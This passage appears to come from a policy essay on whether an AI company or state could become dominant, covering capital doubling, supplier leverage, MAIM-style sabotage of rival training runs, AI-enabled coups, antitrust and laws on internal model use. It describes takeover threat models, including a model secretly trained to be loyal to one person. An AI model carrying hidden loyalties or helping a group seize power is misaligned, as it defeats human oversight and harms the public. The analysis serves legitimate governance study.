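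Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end of that period. The result depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes.

| Time for the company's capital to double | Time to grow from $1 trillion to more than $400 trillion |
|---|---|
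| 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 2 years and 2 months |
| 1 year | 8 years and 8 months |

The table assumes that nobody else's capital grows in the meantime. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI arrives, so the company would have to keep its monopoly for more than eight years. Developers' leads so far have lasted weeks or months. Davidson later added a note that the company might have much better AI than this by the time it started building, which made him think fast doubling more likely. The first $1 trillion would also be hard to find, since it is almost 15 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate.

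A company does have one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival. Kokotajlo thought a company could use trade to win by selling software, medicines and games to the public, spending the proceeds on raw materials and labour, and keeping its best AI and best machines for itself. Once its robots could maintain and expand their own factories, it would no longer need customers, and the money it had paid to everyone else would buy very little.

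Davidson's main reply was that the company would depend on suppliers with bargaining power. If ASML's help would save the leading developer many months, ASML could ask for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up would pay $40 billion for that help. The leader would then have to offer at least about that much to get it sooner, and each supplier with no close substitute could make a similar demand. Governments can also tax whatever the company does in their countries.

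Kokotajlo answered that a company with superhuman AI could get round ASML by buying it, hiring away its staff, outbidding it for parts or stealing its data. Davidson thought theft would be difficult, because much of the knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that starting again from the parts would take many months. But he accepted that a leader that could stop others from developing similar AI for years would be in a much stronger position, because ASML would then have no other developer to wait for.

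All this assumes that the company's own government does not intervene. Davidson points out that a company with so much industry could turn it into military power, so the government would have very strong reasons to step in. The company would have to keep the government from intervening for the whole period in the table, perhaps by lobbying and making ministries dependent on its services.

### Rivals who would sabotage a leader

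Foreign governments might also intervene. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military superiority that AI could bring in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A country might gain weapons that let it overpower others without threatening their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a state's power and water systems. Or it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, for example by finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, leaving its rivals unable to strike back.

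AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argue that no major power would wait for a rival to reach that second level. A rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. So a state that sought dominance should expect others to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age.

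The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage a training run, so that the finished model is disappointing. (The Stuxnet computer worm did something similar to Iran's nuclear programme by making its centrifuges fail.)
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power station.
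5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which makes sabotage hard to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a leader couldn't protect itself by going underground, because a buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. A country whose AI is four months behind could draw level by delaying the leader's project four months, without having to destroy it.

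They therefore oppose a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. A giant desert compound would be visible to satellites, and China would have every reason to attack it before it succeeded.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Everybody can see a nuclear explosion, but a rival may not know that an AI project is close to success, particularly if the work is done in ordinary data centres that also serve customers. An attack on a nuclear power's territory could start the war it was meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may make projects much better at detecting and resisting covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only credible threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

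Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to make the stand-off safer, including agreed inspections, clear warnings about which actions would provoke which responses, and data centres far from cities. They say that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. But American companies openly pursued superintelligence throughout 2025 and 2026, and no government is publicly known to have disabled a rival's project. Perhaps no project was close enough to superintelligence to be worth attacking, or perhaps the threat of attack is weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues think.

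Sabotage is a bigger problem for a company than for a country. A company can hire guards and security engineers, but it can't deter a missile strike. If it came close to dominance, it would need its government's protection, and the government could ask for a lot in return.

### Taking over a government from inside

A small group could also become dominant by seizing control of a state that already has a large lead, which is why Davidson brings up coups. The United States as it is now would probably not make the huge effort needed to block diffusion, but a group that had seized power and wanted more might. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could also forbid any trade that helped other countries.

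Coups usually require many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. In other work, Davidson and his colleagues have described how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed nobody else. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them and wait for the army and the ministries to adopt it. Or a few people could have sole access to a model much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

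Only the last of these depends on a developer keeping its best model to itself. A hidden loyalty would be more dangerous in a model the developer sold, because more institutions would rely on it. Selling access widely therefore reduces the risk from exclusive use but may increase the risk from hidden loyalties.

None of this is possible with present systems, because governments and armies still depend on people, and models make too many mistakes to replace them. How quickly that changes depends partly on what governments choose. They can keep people in the chain of command, buy from several developers, and have outsiders test models for hidden loyalties before relying on them.

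### What antitrust law can stop

A company would have to deal with competition law long before it had half of the world's factories. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its data with competitors and restricted its exclusive contracts, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The case took almost five years to reach that order, and the chatbot industry appeared in the meantime. An earlier case against the telephone company AT&T ended in a break-up, about ten years after the lawsuit began.

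American law allows a company to be dominant, but not to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. A developer that used its own model to design cheaper chips and won customers with lower prices would break no rule. Courts also usually allow a company to refuse to sell to its rivals, so keeping a model private would rarely be illegal in itself. A developer would be at greater legal risk if it signed exclusive contracts for scarce chips, or forced customers who wanted its model to buy its other products too.

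Antitrust law works faster against takeovers, because companies must notify the authorities of large deals and wait before completing them. This matters for a developer with plenty of money and few complementary assets, since buying established companies would be the quickest way into their industries. A developer that built its own factories would mostly avoid this review.

Competition authorities also answer to governments, which may not want to weaken a national champion. A company could argue that breaking it up would give the lead to China, and the argument would be more persuasive the further ahead the company was.

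### What control over releases can stop

The US government can act much faster than a court. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to new models at its request or on its orders, without first fighting for years in court, so a government that wants to keep a powerful model from the public can probably do so.

But controls like these restrict outsiders' access, while the danger in the five-step argument comes from what the developer does with its own model. To prevent that, officials would have to order the company to stop running the model or take over its computers. An American president would probably need a clear basis in law for such a seizure. When Harry Truman took control of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

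Officials who learned that a company had an extraordinary private model might prefer to use it for intelligence, weapons or economic policy rather than switch it off. That would make the company less likely to dominate its own country but increase the chance of that country dominating others.

### Laws on internal use

A government can't restrain a private model it doesn't know about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far the main AI laws, as of January 2026, covered models that developers use only internally.

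| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | European Union's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but it doesn't define "extensive" use | Yes, with the same gap | Probably in many cases, but this is unsettled |
| What do regulators receive about internal models? | A confidential summary of risks every quarter | The same | Mainly a high-level description of safety procedures |
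| How do they know which developers to ask? | No register | Developers must register and renew every two years | They can request documents, but need to know what to ask for |
| When must developers report a serious incident? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | The code of practice requires reports even on unreleased models |

California and New York both require a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an immediate risk of death or serious injury. California also protects some employees who report dangers, but New York's law, which is due to take effect in January 2027, does not. A proposed federal law would have given officials the right to see a developer's code and model, but its penalties applied only if the developer released the model. A company that never released a model could have ignored the law, and officials might never have found out.

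The quarterly summaries would tell regulators more, but Kwon and Casper point out that nobody independent checks them. Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are important enough to disclose. A system that passes a review in January could get new training, tools and permissions every week, and might be able to do far more by March. By comparison, American nuclear power plants have government inspectors on site.

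A company could also use a model privately, benefit from it, and release it before the next quarterly summary was due. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

Pistillo mainly examines whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all, which he considers an open question. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". A general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Almost any useful internal model would meet that condition, because it needs tools and access to the company's files.

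However, the Act exempts systems built only for scientific research, as well as testing before a release. Pistillo also quotes an explanatory passage that excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights.

That exclusion might cover only some of the four uses in the January story. Advice to the chief executive looks like a purely internal process, and trading with the company's own money might be one too. A chip that runs the company's chatbot is harder to classify, because customers depend on it. Messages designed to sway voters could affect people's rights, so a developer would have trouble claiming the exclusion for them. A model that only staff in California used might also fall outside the Act, unless people in the EU used its output.

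Even a law that covered every internal model might not limit the advantage a developer gained from one. California's and New York's rules on internal use address catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping human control. If a developer had a private model that excelled at trading and chip design, the regulator would have no grounds to object as long as the developer filed the required summaries on time.
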